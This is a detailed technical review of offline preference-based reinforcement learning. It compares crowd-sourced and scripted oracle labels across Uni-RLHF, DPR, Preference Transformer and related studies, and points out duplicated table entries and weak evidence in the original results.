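Several entries in Yuan and colleagues' tables can't be right. The task-reward baselines for IQL and CQL match, to the last digit, the results Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2022) published in *CORL* for their library of offline algorithms. Yuan and colleagues used that library, so they probably copied the baselines instead of running them again. If so, the baselines average four runs, not three.

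For TD3+BC, something went wrong in the copying. The three Walker2d baselines are IQL's, including the standard deviations:

| Dataset | TD3+BC baseline in Uni-RLHF | TD3+BC in CORL | IQL in CORL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d-medium | 80.91 ± 3.17 | 82.71 ± 4.78 | 80.91 ± 3.17 |
| Walker2d-medium-replay | 82.15 ± 3.03 | 85.62 ± 4.01 | 82.15 ± 3.03 |
| Walker2d-medium-expert | 111.72 ± 0.86 | 110.03 ± 0.36 | 111.72 ± 0.86 |

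The table's average of 76.45 is correct, since it matches the average of CORL's own TD3+BC scores, although the nine printed scores average 76.05. Two Adroit baselines for TD3+BC, door-human and door-cloned, match CORL's results for a different method, which imitates the best tenth of the recordings. These two errors are tiny because every score involved is below 1.

The oracle-label score printed for IQL with the transformer on Hopper-medium-replay, 64.42 ± 21.52, is an error that repeats the TD3+BC baseline for that dataset. Judging from the printed average, the true score was probably about 59. Oracle labels are narrowly ahead of crowd labels in that row with either score.

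Repeated scores also weaken a result about choosing which pairs to label. In their test with 100 crowd labels, Yuan and colleagues report 46.95 ± 11.91 for random pairing on a medium-sized AntMaze, using IQL. Their main results give the same score for CQL with 2,000 labels. The score for a third way of choosing pairs, 62.69 ± 7.51, is identical to IQL's main result with 2,000 labels. Until someone explains the overlap, the evidence that choosing pairs by disagreement beats random pairing comes only from the other task, Hopper-medium-replay.

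Yuan and colleagues report crowd-label scores for the Adroit tasks pen-expert, door-expert and hammer-expert, but their list of annotated datasets and their instructions to workers include only the "human" and "cloned" versions of these tasks. They don't explain where the crowd labels for the expert versions came from. The version in the ICLR 2024 proceedings has the same gap and the same repeated entries.

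Leaving out the three expert tasks puts crowd labels ahead in two more Adroit comparisons, both with the MLP. They lead 21.1 to 19.3 for IQL and, narrowly, 3.4 to 3.2 for CQL. Their overall wins rise from 7 to 9 out of 18. Because this count depends so much on three doubtful tasks, it is poor evidence that either source is better.

### What plain imitation would score

Tarasov and colleagues ran plain imitation on all 24 datasets, which shows what a policy can score there without any labels.

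| Tasks | Plain imitation | IQL, oracle labels, MLP | IQL, crowd labels, MLP | IQL, task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 50.4 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 81.6 |
| AntMaze | 17.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 | 57.2 |
| Adroit | 52.3 | 53.5 | 49.3 | 59.4 |

On the locomotion tasks, IQL with the task reward improves on imitation by 31 points. Oracle labels recover 75% of that improvement and crowd labels 73%, so the two sources are close here. CQL with either source, and TD3+BC with crowd labels and the MLP, average little more than imitation, so their scores are almost no use for comparing the labels.

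Adroit is also a poor test of the labels. On pen-human, IQL scores 50.2 from oracle labels and 57.3 from crowd labels with the MLP, but imitation, which uses no preference labels, scores 71.0. On the human and cloned versions of the door and hammer tasks, nearly every method scores close to zero, including the baselines. In AntMaze, TD3+BC likewise fails in the four larger mazes with every kind of reward, so its average depends on the two small ones.

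HalfCheetah-medium is different because the runs barely vary. Imitation scores 42.4, and training on the task reward scores 48.3. With the MLP, IQL scores 47.0 from oracle labels and 43.3 from crowd labels, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2. Oracle labels recover about 78% of the improvement from imitation to the task reward, and crowd labels recover 15%. The 3.7-point gap between oracle and crowd labels is small, but it is one of the most reliable differences in the benchmark.

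Policies trained on preference labels can score higher than the baseline trained on the task reward. On the Adroit task pen-expert, CQL scores −1.4 with the task reward, 138.3 with oracle labels and 121.1 with crowd labels. Oracle labels contain no information that the task reward lacks, so something else must have caused the baseline's low score. Tarasov and colleagues found that CQL is extremely sensitive to its settings, and singled out Adroit as a domain where settings from another implementation worked badly.

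### A second group tries the crowd labels

In *DPR*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reran the locomotion experiments on Uni-RLHF's crowd labels with five seeds. The rerun averages below come from their nine individual scores. Two of these averages, both for the transformer, differ by more than a point from the published averages of 71.5 for IQL and 51.8 for TD3+BC.

| Algorithm and reward network | Yuan and colleagues | Pang and colleagues |
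|---|---|---|
| IQL, MLP | 73.3 | 72.4 |
| IQL, transformer | 69.1 | 75.7 |
| CQL, MLP | 50.1 | 52.4 |
| CQL, transformer | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| TD3+BC, MLP | 51.9 | 45.9 |
| TD3+BC, transformer | 71.8 | 53.8 |

The rerun reproduces the IQL result with the MLP well, but not the TD3+BC result with the transformer, which was the best case for crowd labels. That score is 18 points lower in the rerun, and 10 points below what Yuan and colleagues got from oracle labels. Scores on single datasets changed much more. On Hopper-medium the score fell from 99.4 to 22.4, and on Hopper-medium-replay it rose from 41.4 to 87.1. With IQL and the transformer, the Hopper-medium-replay score rose from 22.7 to 88.8, enough to put crowd labels ahead of the original oracle result.

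Since the labels were the same, these swings must come from training the reward model and the policy. They are as large as most of the differences that Yuan and colleagues attribute to the label source.

Pang and colleagues mainly aimed to replace the reward network with a diffusion model, a kind of network that learns to remove random noise from data. Their method adds noise to a recorded state and action and has the network estimate that noise. Each step gets a value D = exp(−e), where e is the squared error of the estimate, so D lies between 0 and 1. Training raises D for every step of a preferred segment and lowers it for every step of a rejected one. The reward is −log(1 − D), averaged over ten noise levels. An error of 0.1 gives D = 0.90 and a reward of 2.35, while an error of 2 gives D = 0.14 and a reward of 0.15.

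A second version makes two estimates for each step, one on the assumption that it came from a preferred segment and the other on the assumption that it came from a rejected one. D is then the first estimate's share of the total:

$$D = \frac{D_{\text{preferred}}}{D_{\text{preferred}} + D_{\text{rejected}}}$$

Like the +1 and −1 scores of Xu and colleagues, both versions apply each label to every step of a segment separately rather than to the sum.

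| Algorithm | Crowd labels, best of MLP and transformer in the rerun | Crowd labels, second diffusion version | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 75.7 | 79.3 | 81.6 |
| CQL | 57.0 | 77.6 | 78.3 |
| TD3+BC | 53.8 | 81.2 | 76.5 |

With this reward model, all three algorithms trained on crowd labels score no more than about two points below the task-reward baseline. So on these nine datasets, most of the loss that Uni-RLHF reports for CQL and TD3+BC came from the reward network. Pang and colleagues also report clear gains for CQL with oracle labels, so the method does more than compensate for human mistakes. They say they don't know why it works better than the Bradley-Terry approach.

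### Two labels go a long way

High scores with crowd labels would be weaker evidence of label quality if almost any labels could produce them. Pang and colleagues incidentally tested this when they trained the first version of their reward model on fewer pairs. They trained the policies with IQL.

| Dataset | 2 pairs | 50 pairs | 2,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d-medium-expert | 109.1 | 111.9 | 111.9 |
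| Hopper-medium | 72.5 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| HalfCheetah-medium-expert | 60.6 | 91.1 | 88.0 |
| Hopper-medium-replay | 33.9 | 78.3 | 87.5 |
| Average of all nine | 64.8 | 76.9 | 78.8 |

With two comparisons, the policy reaches 82% of the score it reaches with 2,000. On Walker2d-medium-expert and Hopper-medium, two comparisons work nearly as well as 2,000. This fits the "survival instinct" found in offline reinforcement learning, where policies can perform well on such datasets even when the rewards are wrong. With the second version of the reward model, 50 pairs gave a slightly higher score than 2,000 (81.3 against 79.3). Pang and colleagues suspect that ambiguous labels in the larger set distorted the reward model.

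If 1,998 further labels hardly matter on a dataset, that dataset can't show whether the labels should come from people or a script. Hopper-medium-replay and HalfCheetah-medium-expert are much better tests, but Hopper-medium-replay is also where results differ most between reruns.

Pang and colleagues also passed the learned rewards to PPO, an online algorithm that acts in the simulator and so lacks the protection of staying close to recorded data. With the MLP reward learned from Walker2d-medium-expert, PPO earned an average return of −6, compared with 1,927 using the task reward. Offline, IQL had scored 109 with the MLP reward on that dataset. PPO is a harsher test than offline training because it also reaches states that the recordings never contain, where nobody should expect the reward model to be accurate. The result still shows that a good offline score does not guarantee a good reward.

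### Five Atari games

Yuan and colleagues also compared crowd and oracle labels on recordings of five Atari games. Workers watched two-second clips and gave 2,000 labels per game. The policies come from a version of CQL for discrete actions, and the figures are raw game scores.

| Game | Task reward | Oracle labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 78.2 ± 7.8 | 62.4 ± 7.8 | 64.5 ± 10.6 |
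| Breakout | 79.9 ± 42.0 | 3.0 ± 1.0 | 33.5 ± 10.8 |
| Enduro | 196.9 ± 4.9 | 189.5 ± 8.3 | 191.5 ± 8.3 |
| Pong | 14.5 ± 2.6 | 18.5 ± 2.2 | 18.6 ± 2.1 |
| Qbert | 11,013 ± 1,656 | 8,171 ± 2,388 | 11,302 ± 313 |

Policies trained on crowd labels score higher than those trained on oracle labels in all five games. If the label source made no difference, this would happen by chance one time in 32. But in Boxing, Enduro and Pong, the difference is well within the variation between runs. It is large and clear only in Breakout, though there is probably a difference in Qbert too.

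Yuan and colleagues suggest that people notice details of play that a simple sum of rewards misses. This is plausible, but the instructions for Breakout, Enduro and Qbert told workers to prefer the clip with the higher score, as the script does. A careful worker could therefore improve on the script only where the rule leaves room for judgement.

Crowd labels can be more informative than scripted labels when two clips have the same score. In Breakout, players score only when the ball hits a brick, so many pairs of two-second clips are probably tied. A script that compares scores can't rank these pairs, but a worker can see that one player is about to miss the ball. The crowd's advantage would then come from sparse rewards and short clips rather than a subtle human understanding of the game. Counting the tied pairs and testing longer clips would help check this explanation.

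In Pong, CQL learns better policies from rewards trained on either crowd or oracle labels than from the task reward. As with pen-expert, oracle labels can't contain more information about the task than the reward that produced them. But a learned reward gives some credit at every step, which may be easier for CQL to learn from than the task reward's occasional points.

### Three driving tasks

For the driving task, Yuan and colleagues trained IQL on recordings from a traffic simulator and report a different metric, how often the car reached its goal.

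| Task | Task reward | Oracle labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise on a straight road | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Left turn at a crossing | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Avoid cars that cut in | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The standard deviations are 0.04 or less. On average, policies trained on crowd labels do as well as those trained on a reward formula that took several rounds of revision, and better than those trained on oracle labels made from that formula. Almost all of the crowd labels' advantage over the task reward comes from the left turn. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the car trained on the task reward runs into a vehicle ahead at the crossing, while the car trained on crowd labels stops and waits.

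They describe the crowd-trained policy as more conservative, but their measurements support this only on the straight road, where its average speed was 12.6, against 13.7 for the policy trained on the task reward. In the left turn, the crowd-trained policy was slightly faster, 10.0 against 9.8, and reached the goal more often.

A better explanation may be that the written rules match the success rate more closely than the task reward does. The rules put reaching the goal and avoiding crashes before everything else, while in the task reward a crash cancels out only 40 metres of travel. Suppose one car covers 48 metres in a five-second clip and hits another vehicle at the end, while a second car waits behind stopped traffic and covers 5 metres. If the other terms are equal, the first earns 48 − 40 = 8 and the second earns 5. The oracle therefore labels the clip with the crash as better, whereas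 a worker who follows the rules chooses the one where the car waited.

Without a plain-imitation score for each task, it is also unclear which policies improved on the recorded driving. Each dataset has 800 runs from a moderately good driver, which succeeded between 40% and 80% of the time depending on the task, and 200 from an expert that succeeded at least 95% of the time. The overall success rates of the recordings are therefore between 51% and 84%, and the nine results in the table cover nearly the same range, from 52% to 85%.

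### Scoring by the task reward

In the D4RL comparisons, scoring by the task reward gives oracle labels an advantage whenever the workers had instructions to judge by something else.

Let J(π) be the average task reward that policy π earns. Write π_task for the best possible policy by the task reward, π_rules for the best possible policy by the workers' written rules, and π_crowd for the policy actually trained on crowd labels. The crowd policy's shortfall then splits into two parts:

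$$J(\pi_{\text{task}}) - J(\pi_{\text{crowd}}) = \big[J(\pi_{\text{task}}) - J(\pi_{\text{rules}})\big] + \big[J(\pi_{\text{rules}}) - J(\pi_{\text{crowd}})\big]$$

The first part can't be negative, because no policy earns more task reward than π_task. It is the task reward lost by asking for something other than task reward, so better workers or more labels will not reduce it. Wrong labels, too few labels and imperfect training all affect the second part, and a single score can't separate the two parts.

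In the made-up example used earlier, the one-legged robot earns 3.9 per step and the one with a normal gait earns 2.95, which comes to 3,900 and 2,950 over a full run of 1,000 steps. A policy that learns exactly the gait specified in the rules therefore earns 24% less than one that learns to hop. The benchmark would record that difference as a loss for crowd labels, even if every label were correct.

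The bias can be more complicated than this, since in practice nobody finds the best policy by either standard. An oracle label misses a fall just after the clip ends. A worker who sees the hopper wobble and rates the clip lower may produce a label that leads to a higher task reward over the whole run.

HalfCheetah allows a partial check of whether the rules are part of the problem. If they are, crowd labels should do worst there, because runs never end early and a preference for stable movement can't help by prolonging them. With IQL, crowd labels trail oracle labels in all six HalfCheetah comparisons (three datasets and two networks), but lead in 5 of the 12 hopper and walker comparisons. This is consistent with the rules being part of the problem, but there are few comparisons and many of the differences are small.

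AntMaze has less of this problem, since the workers' rules and the score both concern reaching the target. On AntMaze, policies trained on crowd labels come within 3 points of those trained on oracle labels with IQL and beat them with CQL. The driving tasks have the opposite bias if the success rate favours the written rules.

Yuan and colleagues used a more direct measure of human intention in a separate experiment. Workers first compared clips of a simulated walker on qualities such as speed and how human it looked. Five people then watched three clips from a policy set to low, medium and high human likeness, without knowing which was which. All five correctly identified the clip with the high setting, and four identified the one with the low setting.

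A similar blind test could compare policies trained on crowd labels with policies trained on oracle labels. If people preferred the crowd-trained walker even though the oracle-trained walker earned more task reward, the difference in score would reflect the instructions given to the crowd workers. If people preferred the oracle-trained walker, wrong labels or poor training would more likely explain the difference.

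## Whether agreement with the oracle predicts a good policy

Three groups have measured how often human labels match oracle labels and also trained policies on the same labels. In each case, the match rate was a weak guide to policy quality. A reliable guide would let researchers judge a set of labels before training anything. Checking the match rate is much quicker than training policies on both human and oracle labels.

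### The same pairs, labelled by a crowd and a script

For *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) gathered about 280,000 votes from 2,033 people in 46 countries. People compared pairs of clips of a simulated two-legged walker that had to learn to stand, walk or run. Fifty people judged each pair. They read a description of the task, watched both clips and chose the first, the second, "equal" or "cannot tell". The most common answer became the label, but the researchers dropped the pair if that answer was "cannot tell". A script produced the oracle labels by comparing the clips' summed task reward.

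Training was online, so the policy kept collecting new behaviour. It acted at random for 1,000 steps and explored without a task for another 9,000. The researchers then sent the crowd 200 pairs of clips, trained the reward model on 100 of the labelled pairs, and trained the policy on the learned reward. They did this every 20,000 steps, for ten rounds in total. Each time, they chose pairs on which several reward models disagreed. After the last round, at step 190,000, the policy trained to step 500,000 without new labels.

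The first round is closest to the offline case because the policies had not yet received any information about their tasks, so the crowd and the script labelled identical pairs. From the second round on, the pairs differed because the policies had learned different behaviour from the two label sources. The first round still only partly matches offline training, because the policy then collected new experience for 20,000 steps under the learned reward.

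Metcalf and colleagues divide each policy's return by the return of a policy trained for just as long on the task reward, so a score of 1.0 means the two returns were equal. The results here are from the first round, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | Crowd labels matching the script | Score from crowd labels | Score from oracle labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 | 0.69 |
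| Run | 58% | 1.01 | 0.96 |

The crowd-trained policies did better on all three tasks, although between 25% and 42% of the crowd labels differed from the script's. The size of their lead is uncertain because Metcalf and colleagues give no spread for these scores. Averaged over the first 190,000 steps, scores from the two label sources differ by at most 0.02, with standard deviations of 0.12 to 0.28, so the early lead either faded quickly or was partly luck. The running result is the least informative because a policy trained on the task reward had probably learned very little running after so few steps, so it was easy to match.

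### Did ties help the crowd?

In the first round, the script never declared a tie, but the crowd did on a fair number of pairs. Each of those ties counts as a mismatch, even though it doesn't contradict the script's choice. If a quarter of the crowd's labels for running were ties, then for every 100 pairs, the crowd would have chosen a clip in 75 and matched the script in 58 of those, or 77%.

Metcalf and colleagues think that the ties explain the crowd's early advantage. The first clips showed mostly formless movement, but the script still picked a winner in every pair. This explanation fits how ties affect the loss function. It also fits the experiments of Lee and colleagues, where a scripted teacher that declared ties did well.

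The differences between the tasks give some further support to the explanation that ties help and opposite labels hurt. The share of ties was similar on all three tasks, so the low match rate for running must come mainly from labels that picked the opposite clip from the oracle. The crowd's lead was also smallest on running, as the explanation predicts, though three tasks can't establish it.

A script with an equality threshold could test this directly, with little work, by relabeling the 173 usable pairs from the first round. If the script's ties raised the scores to the crowd's level, ties would be enough to explain the difference. Without that test, it remains possible that people noticed something useful in the clips, such as a half-successful attempt to stand, that the summed reward did not capture.

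### Annotators who agree with one another

With fifty votes on each pair, Metcalf and colleagues could also measure how far people agreed among themselves. They used Fleiss' kappa, which compares the observed agreement with what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

P is the probability that two annotators of the same pair give the same answer, and Pₑ is what that probability would be if everyone answered at random in the same overall proportions. Kappa is 0 when annotators agree as often as chance would produce, and 1 when they always agree. If chance agreement were 40%, a kappa of 0.1 would mean two annotators agreed 46% of the time, and 0.45 would mean they agreed 67% of the time.

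Agreement among annotators, measured by kappa, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. The crowd labels therefore compared best with the oracle's when agreement was lowest and worst when it was highest. The low early agreement is understandable, since neither clip in a typical early pair looked much like standing or walking.

Perhaps the well-agreed pairs were still the most useful ones within a round. To find out, the researchers split the first-round pairs by a second measure, which scores how strongly the votes favour one clip. If x holds the shares of the vote for the two clips, the score is

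$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\lVert x\rVert - 1}{\sqrt{2} - 1}$$

An even split scores 0 and a unanimous choice scores 1. A 70–30 split scores only 0.19, and an 80–20 split reaches 0.4. Most first-round pairs scored below 0.4. The researchers then trained policies on the 100 pairs with the highest scores, the 100 with the lowest, or 100 chosen at random.

| Pairs used to train the reward model | Stand | Walk | Run |
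|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 with the most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 with the least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Training on the pairs with the most agreement gave worse policies than training on random pairs for standing and walking. It gave better policies for running, but the difference was within one standard deviation. Training on the pairs with the least agreement gave the worst policies on every task.

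These results are also relevant to ties, because a pair that people judged equal gets the same low agreement score as a pair they disagreed on. Selecting for agreement therefore removes ties and leaves mostly clear wins. If ties help, that selection should do harm, as it did on two tasks. But the low-agreement pairs, which included most of the ties, made even worse training data. A mixture of clear wins and ties may work best, or the high-agreement pairs may have shown too narrow a range of behaviour. The high- and low-agreement sets also differed less than their names suggest. With only 173 usable pairs, the top and bottom hundred had 27 in common, and only about 30 pairs reached even moderate agreement.

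### Why the oracle won in the end

The oracle-trained policies pulled ahead after the last labels came in. Each cell gives the crowd's score first and the oracle's second.

| Training steps | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 190,000 | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.40 / 0.42 |
| 190,000 to 500,000 | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.80 / 0.91 | 0.53 / 0.60 |
| Whole run | 0.60 / 0.82 | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.48 / 0.53 |

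Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people can no longer guide a policy well once its behaviour is close to the target, because the remaining differences are hard to see. But they also take the rising agreement between annotators as a sign that choosing became easier. The results for standing fit the first explanation poorly. Standing has by far the largest gap between the policies, even though by the later rounds annotators agreed strongly on most standing pairs and their agreement with the script was rising slightly.

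Annotators may have shared a standard that differs from the task reward, which would explain the walking results better than random errors would. In the last two rounds, the crowd's labels for walking matched the script less often, while agreement between annotators was at its highest. Random errors would have reduced both. The paper's example of a crowd-trained walk also suggests a shared standard, because it is really a run, with both feet off the ground at once.

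The rate at which human labels match a scripted oracle's does not show whether the mismatches help or harm the policy, and both happened in older Atari experiments. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, where policies also learned from demonstrations, human labels did about as well as the oracle's in most games. They did clearly worse in Breakout and Pong, where annotators tried to encourage behaviour that they thought would lead to points, and the learned reward was misaligned with the score. In Beamrider, encouraging such behaviour probably made the human labels better than the oracle's.

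The late gap in the walker experiment is hard to generalise to offline training. In online training, a slightly worse reward model leads the policy to collect worse behaviour, and the next pairs are drawn from that behaviour, so early differences can compound over ten rounds. In offline training the dataset is fixed, so the labels don't affect which behaviour it contains.

### Experts against a script

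Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) made the comparison offline in *Preference Transformer*. They provided expert labels themselves because they expected crowdsourced labels to be noisy and wanted annotators who knew the tasks. Each clip lasted three seconds, and the annotators could declare a tie. Their instructions for the hopper and the walker closely resemble those that Yuan and colleagues later gave to crowd workers, with a steady gait ranked above distance. The label sets were small, with between 100 and 1,000 pairs per dataset.

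The annotators may not have watched the clips carefully. Kim and colleagues report that some sets of 500 pairs took at most ten minutes to label, or 1.2 seconds for each pair of three-second clips. Either the reported time is wrong or the annotators often decided before the clips had finished.

They trained three kinds of reward network (an MLP, a transformer and an LSTM) on the human labels and on a script's labels, then trained policies with IQL. The figures are normalised scores for AntMaze and locomotion and success rates for the robot arm. Each is an average over the four datasets in its group, with eight runs per dataset.

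| Tasks | Task reward | Script, MLP | Expert, MLP | Script, LSTM | Expert, LSTM | Script, transformer | Expert, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 58.8 | 26.4 | 20.2 | 39.0 | 24.3 | 50.5 | 49.3 |
| Locomotion | 84.4 | 79.6 | 62.4 | 85.6 | 71.0 | 80.1 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 77.3 | 72.8 | 73.4 | 68.7 | 77.6 | 74.7 |

The script's labels gave better policies in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception, the transformer on locomotion, depends on the Hopper-medium-expert dataset, where the score was 69.0 with expert labels and 39.1 with the script's, with standard deviations of about 30. Without that dataset, the script's labels score about five points higher on locomotion as well.

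Kim and colleagues plotted how often people's labels differed from the script's on each task, and called disagreement "quite high across all tasks". They attribute this to the script, which does not account for context such as which way a robot is facing. In one example, the script's label favored a walker that was falling over. They conclude that tests with scripted labels can be misleading.

The table suggests a narrower conclusion, that the disagreement rate alone does not determine how good the policy is. That rate depends only on the labels, so it is the same for every network trained on them. Yet the locomotion score from expert labels rises from 62.4 with the MLP to 83.7 with the transformer, while the score from the script's labels barely changes. Whatever made the expert labels harder to learn from, switching to the transformer removed most of the loss. It did the same for crowd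 labels when Yuan and colleagues used it with TD3+BC, although the later rerun did not reproduce that gain.

The AntMaze disagreement may also partly reflect how the script handles ties. Kim and colleagues describe the reward there as zero until the robot nears the goal, so most pairs of short clips should tie. Their script picks a winner anyway, and an arbitrary pick will disagree with a sensible person's choice about half the time. But in another of their examples, the script ranks an overturned robot higher because it is closer to the goal. A reward of that kind can't measure this difference, so the example doesn't fit their definition unless that comparison used a different reward.

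An, Lee and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison with several offline algorithms in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*. They reused the human labels for the hopper and walker and collected their own for other tasks by the same procedure. IQL with the transformer reward scored about the same with human and scripted labels. CQL with that reward did much worse with the scripted labels, even though they agree perfectly with the oracle. The effect of the label source depended on the algorithm, as it had in the crowd experiments.

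### Learned rewards that match the task reward

A reward model's agreement with the task reward might predict policy quality better than the labels' agreement does, since the policy is trained on the learned reward rather than the labels. In *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) measured the reward model's agreement by correlating the learned reward with the task reward across every step in a dataset. They used human labels from Kim and colleagues and from An and colleagues as collected, with no errors added. They compared Preference Transformer with their own method, SARA, which condenses all the preferred clips into a single vector and rewards behaviour that resembles it. They trained policies on each method's rewards with IQL.

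| Dataset | Correlation, Preference Transformer | Correlation, SARA | Score, Preference Transformer | Score, SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium-replay | 0.04 | 0.39 | 74.5 | 84.7 |
| Hopper-medium-expert | −0.09 | 0.55 | 89.6 | 80.5 |
| Walker2d-medium-replay | 0.34 | 0.73 | 74.4 | 78.2 |
| Walker2d-medium-expert | 0.50 | 0.84 | 109.7 | 108.4 |
| Kitchen-partial | 0.22 | 0.39 | 59.5 | 64.8 |
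| Kitchen-mixed | 0.01 | 0.06 | 53.3 | 50.5 |

SARA's rewards correlate better with the task reward on all six datasets, but its policies score higher on only three. On Hopper-medium-expert, the reward with a slightly negative correlation produced the better average score, which even exceeded the 80.8 from training on the task reward. The standard deviations there range from 28 to 48 points, so the ranking could easily change in a rerun.

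A correlation over the whole dataset combines comparisons between different states with comparisons between actions in the same state. It rises when the reward model correctly scores a fast, upright stretch of movement above a fall, but choosing a good action depends only on which action is better in the current state. A reward model can get most comparisons between states wrong and still rank the available actions usefully. On some datasets, offline training also produces good policies from bad rewards because it stays close to the recorded behaviour.

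### Labels that disagree more often than a coin

The most extreme mismatch between label agreement and policy quality is on a task where a simulated hand has to turn a pen. Preference Transformer released human labels for this task, 100 pairs for each of two datasets, although the paper does not include the task. Yang and colleagues found that 60% of the labels for pen-human and 55% for pen-cloned contradict the task reward. The policies they trained on these labels scored 70.2 and 89.0, respectively.

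Rajaram and colleagues say experts provided the human labels in this collection, so the rates are not evidence about crowd workers. The rates would be remarkable for any annotator, because someone who can't tell the clips apart and guesses should contradict the script half the time, and someone with some ability should contradict it less often.

Random guessing could produce slightly more contradictions than agreements by chance. It would produce 60 or more contradictions in 100 pairs about 3% of the time, and 115 or more in the two sets' combined 200 pairs about 2% of the time. Guessing is therefore unlikely but not excluded. A modest rate of random errors is ruled out, because a flip rate of 0.2 would produce only about 20 contradictions in 100 pairs.

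The way of counting could make a large difference. If a human tie counts as a contradiction whenever the script names a winner, the rate is c = t + (1 − t)k, where t is the share of ties and k is the share of the other labels that oppose the script. Solving for k gives

$$k = \frac{c - t}{1 - t}$$

With c = 0.6 and no ties, k is 60%. If 30% of the labels were ties, k would be 43%. If half were ties, k would be only 20%, and the labels would be fairly good. Yang and colleagues define the rate as the fraction of preferences that contradict the reward, but they don't explain how they count ties.

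The definition of the reward also matters. Yang and colleagues call the pen reward sparse. If many pairs have equal sums under it, the script can't rank the clips in those pairs, and the count depends on how it breaks ties. A coding error is also possible. In the original labels, 1 means that the second clip is better, while in Yang and colleagues' notation, it means the first. Reversing the labels by mistake would turn a contradiction rate of 40% into 60%. Nothing suggests that this happened, but it would be easy to check.

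The annotators may also have judged by something other than summed reward, which can push their rate of disagreement with the oracle above one half even if they made no mistakes. Kim and colleagues publish instructions for their other tasks but none for the pen task. If the annotators judged mainly by how each clip ended, as Yuan and colleagues' rule for the pen task requires, they could often have chosen the clip with the lower summed reward.

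### Whether the labels hold the pen policies back

Yang and colleagues conclude that the quality of the human labels is the main bottleneck for their method on the pen task. If so, policies trained with better information should outperform those trained on the human labels. An and colleagues trained policies on the task reward, which contains everything a perfect label could convey. Several methods have used the human labels.

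| Training signal and method | Pen-human | Pen-cloned |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward, IQL | 53.8 | 51.3 |
| Task reward, CQL | 44.2 | 42.4 |
| Human labels, transformer reward with IQL | 53.0 | 42.9 |
| Human labels, transformer reward with CQL | 31.6 | 18.3 |
| Human labels, LiRE | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| Human labels, An and colleagues' method | 76.3 | 75.1 |
| Human labels, Yang and colleagues' method | 70.2 | 89.0 |

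The two best methods used the supposedly very poor labels and beat both algorithms that had the true reward. With the same 100 labels for pen-human, scores ranged from 4.5 to 76.3 depending on the method. The lowest scores come from LiRE, which learns from ranked lists of segments and, according to Yang and colleagues, needs segments that recur across comparisons. Some of these scores vary widely between runs. For IQL with the task reward, the standard deviation is about 37 over five runs. Rajaram and colleagues also found that scores on the Adroit tasks varied a great deal between runs and were "quite similar across models".

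Imitation may explain why the high scores are possible. The pen-human recordings are demonstrations by people, and plain imitation of them scored 71.0 in the runs by Tarasov and colleagues, with no labels at all. Both of the best methods contain an element of imitation. An and colleagues' method skips the reward model and measures the distance d between the policy's actions and those in a segment. For a preferred segment at distance d₊ and a rejected one at distance d₋, it maximises

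$$s = \log\frac{e^{-d_+}}{e^{-d_+} + e^{-\lambda d_-}}$$

with λ between 0 and 1. Because λ is below 1, the pull towards the preferred segment is stronger than the push away from the rejected one. If the labels were coin tosses, each segment would be preferred about half the time, and the net effect would be to draw the policy towards all the recordings. Yang and colleagues, for their part, added an imitation term for the pen task after their basic method had performed poorly on it.

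A score of 70.2 on pen-human is therefore about what the demonstrations alone can supply. This explains the higher score of 89.0 on pen-cloned less fully, since half of that data comes from an imitating policy. Measuring how much the labels added would require running Yang and colleagues' system with only the imitation term.

Their paper also cites the small amount of pre-training data to explain why An and colleagues' method does slightly better on pen-human. Pen-human has only 25 demonstrations, so the shortage of data could account for its lower score as easily as the difference between 60% and 55% contradictions.

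### What the flip experiment can show

To support their conclusion about the labels, Yang and colleagues corrupted scripted labels on four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had to run, walk, stand or jump. They chose these tasks, and others from the same suite, because the usual D4RL datasets can produce good policies from wrong rewards. The suite's recordings come from a policy that sought out novelty and had no task, so a policy trained on them has to rely on the labels to learn anything useful.

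Their method splits learning into two stages. In the first, without rewards or labels, it learns a vector B(s) for each state that helps to predict where behaviour will lead. In the second, it looks for a vector z that points towards the preferred segments and away from the rejected ones:

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{\cos(z,\,z_+)}}{e^{\cos(z,\,z_+)} + e^{\cos(z,\,z_-)}}$$

Here z₊ and z₋ are the averages of B over the preferred and the rejected segment, and the policy takes z as a description of its task. Because z has only 50 or 100 entries, it has little capacity on its own to fit individual wrong labels, although training also adjusts B. The cosine also limits the influence of wrong labels. It lies between −1 and 1, so two segments can differ by at most 2, and at that difference a wrong label gets only about seven times the weight of a correct one. An ordinary reward model puts no limit on this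 ratio.

With 2,000 scripted labels, performance declined gradually as the noise increased. At a noise level of 0.2, the method still scored higher than every competing offline method. As the level approached 0.5, the scores of all the label-based methods dropped and this method's lead narrowed.

These noise levels may be milder than they look. The main text describes the corruption as flipping labels, but in the appendix's procedure a corrupted label becomes either its opposite or a tie. If those are equally likely, a level of 0.2 reverses 10% of the clear preferences and turns another 10% into ties, which the loss ignores. About 11% of the remaining preferences are then wrong. At a level of 0.5, 33% would be wrong, so correct labels would still outnumber wrong ones two to one. The corruption also turns some original ties into arbitrary preferences, which adds some further noise.

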